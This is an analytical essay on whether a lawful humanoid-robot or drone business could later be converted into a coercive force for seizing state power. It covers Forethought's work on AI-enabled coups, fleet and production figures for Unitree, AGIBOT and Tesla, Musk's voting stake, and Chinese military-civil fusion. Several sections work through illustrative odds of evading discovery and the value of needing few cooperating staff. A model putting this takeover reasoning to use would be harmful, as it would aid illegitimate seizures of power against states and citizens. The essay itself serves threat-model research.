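# Civilian robot and drone industries as cover for later military conversion

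## The claim and the industries it concerns

The idea that a civilian robot industry could serve as cover for a later military force comes from a small literature on AI-enabled seizures of power, in which one person or a small group tries to take control of a state by using AI systems for work that once needed the cooperation of soldiers, police and officials. Such a group would still need physical force, or a believable threat of it. Some writers, among them researchers at Forethought, an organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, doubt that the group would have to build that force in secret. A firm that sells or leases humanoid robots, drones or logistics machines can build factories, fill them with orders and place machines all over a country. Each of these steps is legal and probably popular, and any turn to force would come only after them.

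In a covert build-up, a group constructs a military force in secret. It has to hide workshops, suppliers, payments and staff, and anyone who finds them has probably found evidence of a crime. In an open build-up, a lawful civilian business expands its factories, fleets and revenue publicly, and has to hide only an intention to convert them to military use. The owner may not have that intention at first. He can build robots for honest reasons and change his mind ten years later, or lose control of the firm to somebody else, so the word "cover" suggests more planning than the claim needs.

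The claim requires someone who can decide for the whole firm. Founders of technology companies often keep this kind of control. For example, the founder of Unitree, a robot maker in Hangzhou that listed in Shanghai in August 2026, owns about 35% of the shares and holds 68.78% of the votes, according to an unofficial English translation of the company's draft prospectus (Unitree, 2026). Having this control implies nothing about what founders want to do with it.

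### Converting factories and converting fleets

Conversion means turning civilian factories or machines to military or coercive use. It takes two forms, which people conflate when they ask how quickly a robot company could convert. Factory conversion switches a production line from civilian to military goods. Fleet conversion redirects deployed civilian robots or drones to coercion, which means making people or institutions comply through force, the threat of force, surveillance, or the withdrawal of services they depend on.

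Converting a factory is different from converting a fleet. A converted factory can make machines suited to fighting, but it needs new designs, tooling and parts, and the force grows only as fast as the factory can produce machines. A fleet already exists in full when the decision is made. Software might be enough to redirect it, but the robots' bodies, batteries and hands would still limit what it could do. Evidence about one kind of conversion is therefore of little use in judging the other. For example, the car plants that switched to making aircraft in the Second World War are some guide to converting factories, but almost none to redirecting a hundred thousand robots in customers' warehouses.

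Both questions concern dual-use technologies, which have civilian and military applications. Four-legged robots are a current example. Unitree says its machines are for civilian use, and in 2022 it signed an open letter pledging not to weaponise robots. But Reuters reported in August 2026 that Chinese state television had shown an armed Unitree robot accompanying troops on an exercise. Unitree attributes such modifications to third parties, according to Tech Times (2026). Latent military capacity is civilian capacity that could become military but has not. Car plants, fleets of delivery drones and all the robot makers discussed below have it, whatever their owners intend.

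Two lengths of time matter. Conversion time runs from the decision to convert until a usable force exists. Warning time is what remains to the state between noticing the conversion and facing that force. So:

warning time = conversion time − time until someone notices

If a hypothetical factory conversion takes twelve months and inspectors spot it after three, they have nine months of warning. If a fleet conversion takes ten days and nobody spots it until the ninth, only one day remains. If nobody notices before the force is ready, there is no warning, however long the conversion took. A long conversion time therefore protects a state only if someone is watching, and a short one can leave too little warning even when monitoring is good.

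### What the machines can do

Humanoids are two-armed robots, mostly on two legs, whose makers want them to work in buildings designed for people. At the end of 2026 they can still do only a narrow range of things without a remote operator or a script for the particular task. Elon Musk told investors on Tesla's second-quarter call that "There is no humanoid robot that is actually able to do generalized tasks". He had a reason to play down the competition, since he was also promising that Tesla's Optimus would be the first, but the field record mostly supports his claim.

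In the best-known factory trial, Figure 02, a humanoid from the American firm Figure, worked at BMW's plant in Spartanburg, South Carolina, for eleven months and more than 1,250 hours, according to the Czech report *Humanoidi v autofabrikách zatím prohrávají s lidmi* (Centrum.cz). Its only task was loading sheet-metal parts, and it loaded 90,000 of them, about one every 50 seconds. Humanoids of this generation slow down or stop if the part or its position changes. The successor, Figure 03, has done better on a task with more variety. In May 2026 a group of them sorted 249,560 parcels over roughly 200 hours of live video, each robot leaving to recharge after three or four hours, according to Yeniçağ's *Figure 03 insansı robot 9 günde 560 kilometre yol yürüdü*. These figures come from the company. Tech Times puts the usual battery life at two to three hours, so most humanoids would stop within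 about three hours if cut off from their chargers.

Four-legged robots are more technically mature, and simpler because the usual models have no hands. They climb stairs, cross rubble and repeat an inspection route after someone has walked them through it once. Unitree's draft prospectus lists research, industrial inspection and emergency rescue among their uses. The American makers are Boston Dynamics, which makes Spot, and Ghost Robotics, which supplies US special forces. Both are much smaller than Unitree, whose Go2 costs $1,600.

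Small drones need the least modification for military use. An ordinary camera drone can take off, hold its position in wind, fly a preset route, avoid obstacles, follow a person or car, and return when its battery runs low, usually after 30 to 45 minutes. The largest civilian maker is DJI, of Shenzhen. DJI is private and publishes no unit sales, but outside estimates commonly put its share of the world market for consumer and small commercial drones at 70% or more. Autel, also in Shenzhen, is a distant rival. The leading American maker, Skydio, stopped selling to consumers in 2023 and now serves police forces, utilities and the military. Ukrainian and Russian factories may make the most drones, but they build for armies from the start, so they have no civilian production to convert.

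Warehouse robots are by far the most numerous ground-based machines. Amazon, which designs and builds its own, announced in mid-2025 that it had deployed its millionth. Most are low wheeled platforms that slide under a shelf, lift it and carry it across a mapped floor. They do this very well but cannot open a door or climb a kerb, so Amazon's fleet has almost no use as a fighting force, even though it is dozens of times larger than any a humanoid maker could field today. Amazon's leverage would come from switching the fleet off, which is a different form of coercion.

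### How many there are

There is no settled count of humanoid robots. *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (ChinaTechNews, 2026) gives three figures for the first half of 2026. Smart Analytics Global counted 19,100 shipped worldwide, Counterpoint Research counted more than 22,000, and a Chinese industry alliance claimed over 30,000 from Chinese vendors alone. Differing definitions may explain part of the gap, since some machines sold as humanoids roll on wheels. The three groups agree that most humanoids come from Chinese makers. Smart Analytics Global puts the Chinese share at more than 97% of the total, according to *PrimeBOT’s 10,000th personal robot rolls off production line*, a November report in the state-run Global Times.

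The newest figures are Counterpoint's, reported in IT之家's *Counterpoint：今年 Q3 全球人形机器人出货突破 1.6 万台，服务场景成核心增长驱动力* (2026). Makers shipped more than 16,000 humanoids in the third quarter and over 38,000 in the first nine months. The top five hold 85% of the market, led by AGIBOT of Shanghai with 28.8%, Unitree with 26.1% and UBTech with 19.8%. Most of the growth came from parks, shops and reception desks. Counterpoint still describes deployments in manufacturing and warehousing as proof of concept and expects clearer growth there in the first half of 2027.

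Unitree's figures are the best documented because it had to file them. Unitree (2026) said in January that it had built more than 6,500 humanoids in 2025 and delivered more than 5,500 to end customers. Reuters, citing company filings, reports that it also sold 18,000 four-legged robots that year. China Daily's *Unitree IPO draws spotlight to China's fast-growing humanoid robot sector* (2026) reports sales of 33,294 quadrupeds and 5,632 humanoids from 2023 to 2025, so nearly all the humanoids were sold in the last of those years. In its draft prospectus, Unitree set aside about $86 million for a new manufacturing base, a small sum by the standards of heavy industry and some 15% of the money it planned to raise. Most of the rest goes to research on AI models and robot bodies.

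By its own account, AGIBOT has grown faster. It took nearly two years to build its first 1,000 robots, then went from 5,000 to 10,000 in three months, reaching 10,000 on 30 March 2026, as Tech Times reported. By September it had built 20,000, according to Global Times' *Humanoid robot firms including AgiBot report rapid revenue growth* (2026). That is about 1,700 robots a month in early 2026 and between 1,700 and 2,000 a month since, so its production rate seems to have levelled off for now. PrimeBOT, which makes small consumer robots priced from 19,999 yuan (about $3,000), has had the fastest recent growth. It told Global Times that it had doubled its total from 5,000 to 10,000 in two weeks.

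According to the same Global Times report, China is expected to build more than 100,000 humanoids in 2026. Given Counterpoint's figure of 38,000 for the first nine months, that would require over 60,000 in the last quarter. Either the Chinese total includes machines that Counterpoint leaves out, or production will fall well short of it.

It is also unclear how much of this is real demand, and an open build-up needs customers who keep paying. In a Morgan Stanley survey cited by Tech Times, only 23% of prospective industrial buyers were satisfied with the available products. Unitree's revenue rose 70% in the third quarter of 2026 while its net profit fell 17.4%, and Chinese regulators have slowed the listings of other humanoid robot firms while they check whether sales tied to state-backed projects reflect commercial demand, according to Reuters reporting in The Standard's *Unitree's quarterly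 revenue surges 70pc in test for China's robotics sector*.

American output was tiny until this year. Figure and Agility Robotics shipped about 150 humanoids each in 2025, according to Gasgoo's *Unitree Robotics IPO Reaches Key Milestone*. Tesla could change this. It ended production of its Model S and Model X cars in May 2026 and reassigned their line in Fremont, California, to its Optimus humanoid. Output rose from a few dozen a week in the second quarter to several hundred a week in August, and managers aimed for more than 1,000 a week by the end of the year, according to a report by The Information cited in Lambert (2026), *Tesla ramps Optimus to hundreds a week, but the robots can't generalize*. Most of those robots stayed inside Tesla for testing and data collection. On 21 October Tesla announced that production had started on its high-volume lines (ETV Bharat, *Tesla Starts Optimus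 Robot Production, Musk Eyes 20,000 Units A Week*, 2026). Most of a line meant for a million robots a year is in place. On a call covered in Lambert (2026), *Tesla pushes Optimus deliveries to late 2027, says hands still a problem*, Musk said it would take at least a year to reach that rate, about 20,000 a week. He put the first deliveries to outside customers around the end of 2027, once Tesla has solved problems with the hands, the AI and durability, but he has missed many dates of this kind.

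### The example company

Arguments about "a robot company" tend to mix what exists with what somebody imagines, so later sections test the argument on a single invented firm, called the example company. It has leased 100,000 humanoids to warehouses and factories, and it builds 5,000 more each month. It controls its own update channel, the remote link through which a maker changes the software of machines it has sold or leased. It has no weapons. It is a US firm, so US restrictions on Chinese robots would not apply to it.

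No such company exists at the end of 2026. Its fleet would be nearly twice the number of humanoids that all makers have shipped since the start of 2025. That number is around 56,000, adding Counterpoint's nine-month figure to the roughly 18,000 that Global Times' figures imply for 2025. Its customers would also be companies that have barely started buying humanoids. Renault, which has taken a stake in a humanoid maker and has one of the bolder plans among carmakers, wants 350 at work by the end of 2027, according to Centrum.cz.

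The monthly output is much more achievable. It is about three times AGIBOT's recent rate and only a little above Tesla's target for the end of this year. Starting from nothing, and if no robots wore out, a firm building 5,000 a month would need twenty months to reach 100,000, and Tesla's line would need five weeks at its full planned rate. In practice, wear would reduce the total. Yeniçağ reported that Figure retired its Figure 02 robots in September 2026 and sent most of those that remained to a foundry in Finland for recycling, less than a year after unveiling their successor.

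## The case that a lawful business is the better route to force

Most writing on AI-enabled coups concerns forces that already exist. Hadshar's *Extreme power concentration*, an overview for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, lists three ways to turn a state's military AI systems against it: the systems might obey one official instead of the law, somebody might build a secret loyalty into them, or an attacker might hack them. Hadshar mentions building a new force in only one clause, suggesting that a group with an enormous lead in AI labour might do it rapidly and in secret, and she calls this kind of route "even more sci-fi".

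*AI-Enabled Coups*, a report that Hadshar published at Forethought with Tom Davidson and Lukas Finnveden in April 2025, suggests that a group could achieve "broad industrial dominance" and convert it to military power when challenged. The report classes this as secret build-out, although everything before the conversion would happen in public. A dominant firm would list its factories in its annual report, and its customers would know how many robots they had leased, so a search for hidden workshops would miss the build-up.

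In its strongest form, the argument that a lawful business is the better route has five premises:

1. Secrecy is costly and fragile. A hidden force takes years to build, and one informer can end it.
2. A profitable business pays for its own capacity, because customers' money builds the factories.
3. The law and the firm's customers protect it while it grows.
4. General-purpose machines keep the military option open, since a robot that can do many civilian jobs can probably do some military ones.
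5. The hostile step comes last and is short, so the state has nothing to act on beforehand and little time afterwards.

If all five claims hold, someone who wanted a private force would do better to found a robot company than to raise a hidden army. Some of the claims are much better supported than others.

### Secrecy, money and protection

The difficulty of secrecy depends mostly on how long it has to last. In *The Industrial Explosion*, a research note they call rough, Davidson and Hadshar (2025) estimate how fast robots could multiply once robots and other machines can do all the work of making more of them. With today's physical technology and plentiful AI labour, they think the number of robots would double in about a year, rather than a month or a decade. The latest doubling of the world's robots took six years. Davidson and Hadshar also expect the growth rate to double after every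 one to five doublings of the number of robots, as makers learn to build them more cheaply.

A covert group that started with 1,000 machines and wanted 100,000 would need between six and seven doublings. At one doubling a year, that would take nearly seven years. If the pace doubled after every three doublings, it would take a little under five. The group would have to hide its factories, power supply and motor deliveries for all that time.

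But AI also makes secrecy easier. Hadshar notes that the Manhattan Project employed 130,000 people at its peak, and that leaders of large undertakings have always had to persuade their workers that the work was at least acceptable. A group with an AI workforce could avoid having to do this, and would have fewer people who might reveal the plan. So the premise is strong for a large force, whose buildings and supplies are hard to hide, and weaker for a small one. Small forces matter because some past coups succeeded with very few soldiers.

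An open build-up has the financial advantage that its robots can earn money. If each robot leased by the example company earned $1,000 a month after costs, an invented figure, the fleet of 100,000 would bring in $1.2 billion a year, about fourteen times what Unitree set aside for its new manufacturing base. A covert builder would have to find that money elsewhere and explain where it went. Volume also lowers the cost of each machine. In the studies that Davidson and Hadshar collect, costs in the economy as a whole halve after production doubles about three times. The investment firm ARK Invest claims that robots need only one doubling, but does not provide its raw data. At the slower rate, a maker whose cumulative output grew from 1,000 robots to 128,000 would cut its unit cost to about a fifth. Its customers would have paid for most of the production that lowered the cost, and the owner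 could build machines for himself at the lower cost if he later wanted them.

All this assumes that the business makes money, which is uncertain for today's humanoid robot makers. A loss-making firm depends on investors, who can stop funding it.

A firm that builds and leases robots has committed no offence, and the courts would defend its property against a government that tried to seize it on suspicion. Customers who had replaced workers with leased robots would also object to anything that stopped the machines. Davidson and Hadshar expect rival states to compete for the military technologies that cheap physical labour would make possible, and a government in that competition would hesitate to restrain its own leading manufacturer.

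Hadshar illustrates this protection with an invented scenario. An American company, Apex AI, is the first to automate AI research. The US government then merges the country's AI development into one classified project. Apex gets three of the nine seats on the project's council and supplies its security systems and AI advisers. By 2032 AI companies provide most federal tax revenue. When the president proposes to block a merger between Apex and a competitor, economic models running on Apex's own systems predict that this would lead to collapse and to China overtaking the United States. The proposal is quietly dropped. By 2035 Apex's executives could seize the council but no longer need to.

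Hadshar calls the scenario very stylised, and it is evidence of what she fears more than of what governments do. It also concerns AI services, where the supplier advises the officials who are supposed to restrain it. A robot maker doesn't advise officials unless it sells that service too. Customers and governments can still depend on a robot maker, but their dependence can also work against the firm, because it gives them good reason to demand a say in how the firm is run.

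### The military option and the last step

RethinkX, a think tank that forecasts technological disruption, argues in *Why does a large robotic workforce automatically mean a large robotic army?* (2026) that a country with enough robots to run its economy already has a standing robotic force larger than any human army. A humanoid learns a new role through a software update, so nobody has to recruit, train or mobilise it. RethinkX reasons that a workforce that can change roles "in an afternoon" is by definition a military reserve. It adds that a government can risk robots without risking its citizens' lives, which makes force more tempting.

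RethinkX concedes that by "army" it means only the capacity for one. To fight, the robots would still need weapons, hardening against damage, and secure command-and-control, the system through which commanders direct a force and prevent others from directing it. RethinkX also lists hacking and the seizure of privately owned robots among the dangers.

These concessions largely undercut the claim that civilian robots could be converted in an afternoon. A software update might set a warehouse robot to guard a gate or film a crowd, but weapons and hardening are hardware that someone has to make and fit to each machine. RethinkX's own examples also involve added hardware. The US Marine Corps tested four-legged robots with remote weapon systems and an anti-tank rocket launcher, and China's military showed a rifle-armed robot dog at an exercise in Cambodia in 2024. Neither example involved a fleet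 in civilian service.

RethinkX's argument differs from the one about a private owner in two further ways. It concerns nations, which have arsenals, bases and legal authority that a firm's owner lacks, and it describes machines that RethinkX expects but nobody yet sells. Today's humanoids could not switch between two warehouse jobs in an afternoon, let alone take up guard duty. But some forms of coercion, such as surveillance and the withdrawal of services, require no weapons, and a fleet in customers' buildings is better placed for both than a hidden force would be.

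Making money may also conflict somewhat with keeping the military option open. Davidson and Hadshar expect many early robots to be humanoids, because factories and tools are designed for human bodies, but they expect large efficiency gains later from abandoning the human shape. A profit-seeking firm would then replace its humanoids with specialised machines, which may be no more useful for fighting than Amazon's shelf-carrying robots. An owner who kept the general-purpose robots would lose profit, and competitors might notice. Military conversion may therefore be most feasible during the limited period when humanoids are good enough to sell in large numbers but specialised machines have not yet displaced them.

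The fifth premise contains two claims. The hostile step comes last almost by the definition of an open build-up. Whether it is short is an empirical matter, and the comparison with a covert build-up depends on it more than on anything else. To see why, suppose that in each month there is a fixed chance *h* that the authorities discover what is happening. Then:

chance of remaining undiscovered for *t* months = (1 − *h*)^*t*

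The following figures are invented. A covert build-up that lasts five years, with a 2% risk of discovery each month, has a 30% chance of remaining undiscovered to the end. An open build-up has nothing to discover until conversion begins. If conversion takes two months and the monthly risk is ten times higher, at 20%, the chance of completing it undiscovered is 64%, so the open route looks much better.

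The result reverses easily. If conversion takes more than about five and a half months, the covert route has the better odds, and if it takes a year, the open route's chance falls to 7%. If inspectors had a 45% chance of spotting a conversion each month, the open route would lose its advantage even if conversion took only two months. Real risks would vary from month to month, and noticing a conversion is not the same as stopping it. Still, the case for the open route depends on short conversions and poor monitoring.

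### Growing past the state without force

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar treat "outgrowing the state" as a separate route, in which a firm becomes so rich that the government cannot make it do anything. This route needs no violence, since the firm does not have to defeat the government's army.

Hadshar describes a larger version, in which a company or country outgrows the rest of the world. A developer with a temporary monopoly on the best AI could earn trillions of dollars a year, because the world spends about half of its GDP, roughly $50 trillion, on human labour. If it kept the monopoly and grew faster than everyone else for long enough, it would end up with more than 99% of all resources. Existing institutions might keep meeting and passing laws, but it is unclear whether they could carry out an important decision the company disliked.

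She attaches demanding conditions to this. The company would need to start with more than half of world GDP, give up gains from trade in the short term, and prevent its technology from spreading to anyone else. Its members would also have to accept the precedent, because an internal faction that gained more than half of the resources could later do the same to the others. Walmart has the largest revenue of any company, about $680 billion, equal to 0.6% of world GDP. To reach half, it would have to double in size relative to the rest of the world economy more than seven times.

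Outgrowing a single state is easier, but still a long way off. By Hadshar's figures, no country earns more than a quarter of world GDP, so a firm with about forty times Walmart's share could match the largest national economy. Matching a smaller country would take much less. A firm could also gain power over a government well before it outgrew the country's economy. Hadshar argues that if AI companies paid most of the taxes, officials would lose their self-interested reason to keep voters healthy, educated and content, and would attend to the companies instead.

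A firm that is becoming more powerful than the state has no reason to use force while it keeps growing, and doing so would drive away its customers. It would be tempted only if the government tried to break it up or nationalise it before it became too powerful to stop. Conversion "when challenged" would be insurance against that attempt. Even so, the owner would probably start by threatening to withdraw services, which need not hurt anyone.

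### Planned cover and opportunistic conversion

Either a planner or an opportunist could convert a lawful business to force. The planner builds the firm as cover, intending from the start to use it for force. The opportunist builds the firm to sell robots, or buys or inherits it, and turns to force only when something threatens him, such as a prosecution or a forced sale.

The claim that a lawful business is the better route matters only for the planner, who is choosing between routes. The opportunist never considers a secret army, so the fragility of secrecy is irrelevant to him, and the money and legal protection come with the business he already has. For him to be dangerous, only the last two premises need to hold: the machines must have some coercive use, and the owner must be able to turn them to it quickly. The worry about opportunists would therefore remain even if the comparison with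 a covert build-up were wrong.

The opportunist also seems more likely than the planner. A planner would have to count on years of commercial success in an industry where profits are uncertain and fleets wear out fast. He would have to keep control through every sale of shares, and hold to his purpose all that time without confiding in the wrong person. Somebody that determined to seize power might find the state's own military AI a more promising target. The opportunist only has to be running a successful firm when a crisis comes. Hadshar makes the related point that people who start with good intentions may drop them once their power is secure. The opportunist, however, acts because his power is insecure.

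A planner can shorten the conversion by arranging suppliers, software and loyal staff in advance, but an investigator could find any of these arrangements. Under the invented figures, a planner who needs two months for the conversion has a 64% chance of getting through undiscovered, which falls to 47% if planning adds a 0.5% risk of discovery in each of the sixty months beforehand. An opportunist who has prepared nothing might need four months, which would give him a 41% chance. With these numbers, planning improves the odds only if it shortens the conversion by more than about six weeks.

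The opportunist's greatest difficulty may be his own employees. He would have to get engineers who joined a warehouse-robot company to write and send out hostile software within days or weeks, and any of them could refuse or call the police. Hadshar expects AI systems to replace more and more of the staff inside the leading organisations, leaving very few people with a great deal of power. If that happens in a robot company, the opportunist would need fewer people to cooperate. How far the firm has automated its own engineering may therefore matter as much as how many robots it has leased. Checking founders' intentions would be a poor safeguard. It might catch a planner, but an opportunist would not yet have any hostile intentions to find.

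### The dispute over votes at Tesla

Shareholders and investors are already arguing about who should control a large robot fleet. On Tesla's third-quarter earnings call in October 2025, Elon Musk was asked what stood in the way of bringing Optimus to market. He talked about hands, real-world AI and the missing supply chain, then turned to his voting power. He asked whether, if he built "this enormous robot army", he could "just be ousted at some point in the future", according to IBTimes UK's *Experts Call Elon Musk's 'Enormous Robot Army' a Total Distraction*. He said he wanted strong influence over it, not control. At the end of the call he asked for enough votes to have that influence, "but not so much that I can't be fired if I go insane", according to Bloomberg's *Musk Hijacks Tesla Earnings Call to Vouch for His Pay Plan* (2025). He said the right share was in the mid-20s per cent.

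Musk was campaigning for a pay award that shareholders would vote on two weeks later, and his answer was about robots as workers. He did not mention military use, and his answer is not evidence that he intends it. By "army" he may have meant only a very large number. The answer is relevant here only because the head of a company that hopes to build millions of humanoids said publicly that their number made it more important who could dismiss him.

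Tesla shareholders approved Elon Musk's pay award on 6 November 2025, with about 75% of the voting shares in favour. Jacobs (2025), in *Tesla shareholders approve $1 trillion pay package for Elon Musk*, reports that the award has twelve parts and could raise his stake from about 13% to 25%. Musk earns each part only if Tesla reaches a set market value, starting at $2 trillion, and an operational goal. One of these goals is a million Optimus robots, so the award ties Musk's voting power partly to the growth of the robot fleet.

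Musk has not gained any votes from the award so far because he has earned none of its twelve parts, according to Tesla's filing for its 2026 annual meeting, as reported in Mint's *Tesla sets December vote on Elon Musk's CEO role*. Until he earns them, the company's secretary votes those shares in the same proportions as everyone else's, so they give him no extra influence. The filing lists his beneficial ownership as 19.8%. The difference from the earlier 13% probably reflects shares from his 2018 pay package, which the Delaware Supreme Court has reinstated. Shareholders re-elected him as a director on 3 December 2026.

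A merger with SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, could change the balance much faster than the award. Tesla's chair told the December meeting that each company had set up a committee to study a combination, but that they had reached no agreement and might never do so, according to MarketBeat's *Tesla Explores Possible SpaceX Combination as Cybercab Takes Center Stage* (2026). Musk holds about 85% of the votes at SpaceX, where some shares carry ten votes each. IBTimes UK reports a Barclays estimate that if SpaceX bought Tesla, he could own about 37% of the combined company and control 56% of its votes. He could also then earn parts of the award on market value alone, without the million robots. Charles Elson, a corporate governance scholar, told Reuters that the pay package was a distraction from "complete control".

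Half of the votes is the important threshold for the argument about open build-up. Below half, other shareholders can replace the board and the board can remove the chief executive, so an owner who began to frighten people could lose the fleet before he converted it. Above half, he can replace the board, and the outside checks on him are mostly the law and the state. Even below half, the shareholders' check is slow, because they vote at meetings while a chief executive directs the company's engineers every day, including those who run the update channel. A chief executive with 20% of the votes could order an update long before the other 80% had met.

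The fleet is still very small, and deliveries to outside customers are about a year away. Before then, Tesla plans an "Optimus Academy", where 10,000 to 20,000 of its robots will practise a wide range of tasks and generate training data, according to Teslarati's *Tesla reveals Optimus Academy, where robots teach themselves*. Tesla's cars collect such data while customers drive them, but it has no robots in customers' buildings to do the same. Tesla therefore has an ordinary engineering reason to keep thousands of humanoids in its own buildings, and an inspector could not tell from their number what the company might do with them later.

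## The case that rivals, customers and governments would hold the power instead

The first objection to the open build-up is that a firm that makes its living from robots has to put most of them in other people's buildings. Tesla alone decides what happens to the robots in its own buildings, but customers hold the machines placed elsewhere. Suppliers can stop sending parts. Investors, insurers and auditors see some of the books, staff see the work, and competitors own similar machines that a government might call on. An owner who builds in public therefore depends on many outsiders who never agreed to help him.

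The second objection accepts that commercial robots become military ones, but holds that they do so for governments. An army has money, ammunition, training grounds and legal authority, so firms with useful machines tend to end up working for it. An ambitious founder then has a customer much more powerful than he is.

Much of the evidence for both objections comes from writing about how armies acquire technology, not about whether a founder could turn his machines on his own government. Applying it to that second question is an inference.

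### What outsiders could stop

Unitree's record shows that a manufacturer loses control of its robots when it sells them. The company says it does not sell to China's military, and the investigative firm Kharon could not establish how the army got the Unitree robots it has shown on exercises. But Kharon did find, in procurement records from 2018 to May 2025, that at least eight of Unitree's university customers hold licences for classified defence work. One of them, North University of China, recorded its purchase as being for "weapon science and technology". Unitree's pledge against weapons did not bind its buyers. A founder hoping to seize the state would have the same problem, because if he sold 100,000 robots, thousands of buyers could use them as they liked.

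Leasing removes much of this obstacle. The example company still owns its robots, can call them in for maintenance and can change their software through its update channel. Customers keep control of the doors, the building's network and the chargers. A warehouse manager who noticed something wrong could probably stop her own robots, but stopping the whole fleet would require thousands of managers to notice separately. Possessing the robots also doesn't protect customers from an owner who switches them off.

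Leasing does bring in other outsiders, though. If each robot cost $30,000 to build (an invented figure, like the $1,000 a month it was earlier assumed to earn), the first 100,000 would cost $3 billion. The growing fleet would earn only about $1 billion over the twenty months it takes to build them, so someone would have to finance the other $2 billion. A firm that sold its robots, by contrast, would be paid on delivery. Lenders would want to know where the robots are, because the robots are their security. An owner with large profits from another business could do without lenders.

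People with money at stake in a robot maker may still learn little about its military links. Sun (2026), in *The Hidden System Turning Chinese Tech Companies into Military Suppliers*, reports that Unitree's 364-page prospectus describes its tax breaks, revenue and state-linked investors in detail but never mentions defence, the military or the People's Liberation Army (PLA). Auditors check that the robots exist and that customers pay, but have little reason to read the software. An insurer may be better placed to act, because one faulty update could injure people in hundreds of buildings on the same day. It could refuse cover unless the company sent updates to a few sites at a time, which would also slow a hostile update. But nothing obliges an insurer to require this, and a rich enough firm could cover its own losses.

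Suppliers have more obvious power. China makes 90–98% of the permanent magnets that go into drone motors and robot joints, according to *The Next China Shock Will Hit Defence*, a guest commentary for the London defence institute RUSI. It adds that when China tightened export controls, production of Tesla's Optimus "ground to a halt". Kharon found that the Chinese robot maker Unitree also depends, at least for now, on Western technology that it does not control.

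Vertical integration, in which a firm makes its own parts, weakens this check but rarely ends it. Sun notes that Unitree makes its own core components, from laser sensors to joint motors. But a firm that makes motors still needs magnets, and one that makes magnets needs rare earths. A refusal to supply also takes time to have an effect. If the example company held three months of parts, it could build another 15,000 robots after the last delivery, and the 100,000 already in service would keep working until they needed spares. Suppliers can therefore do a lot to slow a factory conversion but very little about a fleet conversion. And the decision to withhold magnets lies with Beijing, which has no particular reason to protect an American government from an American company.

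Competition is harder to judge. If Counterpoint's 28.8% share is right, AGIBOT's rivals together ship about two and a half robots for every one it ships. If the leader's share were 50%, its rivals would ship as many robots as it does, and at 80% they would ship one for every four of the leader's. A government could not use the rivals' robots for defence right away, because it would have to convert them too, and it would be starting later. Competitors probably matter more in peacetime, because uneasy customers can switch to them and their engineers know the industry well enough to notice and report odd purchases.

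A monopoly would end this, but no humanoid maker is close to one. Sun and Nye report in *Policy Support for Robotics Firms Shows Defense Integration* that China's industry ministry counted more than 140 domestic makers at the end of 2025, and that cities are outbidding one another to finance new ones. In the first quarter of 2026, Chinese firms building AI-driven robots closed 210 funding deals worth over 30 billion yuan (about $4.2 billion). As long as cities keep financing rivals, one Chinese firm will struggle to drive them all out of the market.

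Employee protests led Google to leave Project Maven, a Pentagon AI programme, in 2018, but the programme continued without it. According to Severini's *War by Other Means* (2026), a contract that began at $70 million, with $9 million earmarked for Google, grew into a $1.5 billion programme in which Palantir, a data-analysis company, did nearly $800 million of the work. A robot company's owner who tried to use its robots for force would find it harder to get around such a protest than the Pentagon did, because he could hardly give the job to another contractor.

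An automated firm needs fewer willing people, which makes it less likely that anyone will report its owner. Suppose each person whose help he needs has a 3% chance of reporting him, independently of the others. The chance that nobody reports him is about 5% with a hundred such people and 74% with ten. These figures are only illustrative, because real colleagues talk to each other. Replacing staff may also give the owner a new supplier, the laboratory that provides the AI, which could object too. Severini describes such a dispute between the AI company Anthropic and the US Department of War over autonomous weapons. The dispute went to court, but the US military kept using Anthropic's model Claude during its strikes on Iran. A supplier's objection therefore does not always interrupt the service, and a robot maker with its own AI has no such supplier.

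Every firm today is still constrained by at least one of these outsiders. DJI dominates its market but sells its drones, so the buyers hold them. Unitree makes its own motors but has well over a hundred domestic rivals. Tesla builds its own AI, and Musk's vote protects him to some extent from other shareholders, but the company needs Chinese magnets and has no robots in customers' buildings. The example company has removed only one of these obstacles, customers' control of the machines. A firm that removed the rest would attract attention while doing so, at least from competition authorities, but it would not have broken any law against private armies.

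### How commercial robots reach the Chinese army

The evidence for the second objection is stronger, and most of it concerns China. Through its military-civil fusion policy, Beijing encourages civilian firms and universities to help modernise the military. RUSI's commentary relies on Sun's account of this process, which mainly claims that it can work without an order, a classified contract or the firm's consent.

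Sun follows Unitree through the steps. The industry ministry named it a "little giant", a status for promising smaller firms that brings lower taxes, cheaper finance and access to public procurement. Its prospectus lists 75.9 million yuan (about $10.6 million) in tax incentives for the first nine months of 2025. Research and education buyers, including universities, provided 73.6% of its humanoid revenue in the same period, and Kharon's records show that some of those universities do weapons research. In November 2025, the ministry made Unitree's founder a vice chair of the national committee on humanoid standards, where he sits with a research institute of CETC, a state defence conglomerate. Each step makes sense for an ordinary company, but Sun concludes that militarisation is the "default trajectory" for every successful firm in a strategic sector.

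Sun and Nye add that the same officials often run both civilian and defence industry offices. Jiang Guangzhi heads both Beijing's economy and information technology bureau, which gives robot makers grants and subsidised computing, and the city's defence science and technology office. A vice minister of industry runs the national defence industry agency. Sun and Nye think that industrial democracies keep such offices apart and that this separation works as a firewall.

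These two articles share an author, and they are better evidence of the opportunity for military conversion than of conversion itself. Unitree's 15% tax rate is open to any certified high-tech firm. Sun and Nye's example of a purchase is a defence university that paid 209,000 yuan (about $30,000) for humanoid parts, and they infer a military purpose from the specifications.

McFaul, Bresnick and Chou (2025), in *Pulling Back the Curtain on China’s Military-Civil Fusion*, collected 2,857 award notices for AI-related work that the PLA published in 2023 and 2024. They sorted the 338 organisations with at least two awards into state-owned firms, research institutions and "nontraditional vendors", meaning companies that do not report state ownership. Nontraditional vendors made up nearly three-quarters of the 338 and won 764 contracts, more than either of the other groups. But their contracts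 were worth an average of $170,048, compared with $747,340 for state-owned firms.

Some of the private winners make drones. JOUAV, a listed company in Chengdu, won twelve contracts, most of them for drones and related technology. Tengden, founded in 2016 by a former fighter aircraft designer, sold the PLA Rocket Force a medium-sized combat drone, one of the first known cases of a firm outside the state sector supplying a complete weapon system. McFaul and colleagues say small firms bid because a public contract can lead to unpublished ones, margins can be higher than in the crowded civilian market, and registered suppliers get subsidies. They caution that their data omit classified purchases, that some "private" firms almost certainly have hidden ties to the state, and that it is unclear whether military-civil fusion caused the pattern.

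The army does seem to be looking for such firms. CSET's *China's Military AI Wish List*, from the same Georgetown research centre, finds that the PLA's published requests are very explicit and suggests that the PLA writes them this way to reach commercial vendors. The PLA also punishes suppliers: in February 2026 its procurement platform banned a private company with 266 employees for a year for falsifying bids, according to QOSHE's *The Private Firms Powering China's Military AI Push* (2026). A vendor with a few contracts of $170,000 and hundreds of competitors has little bargaining power.

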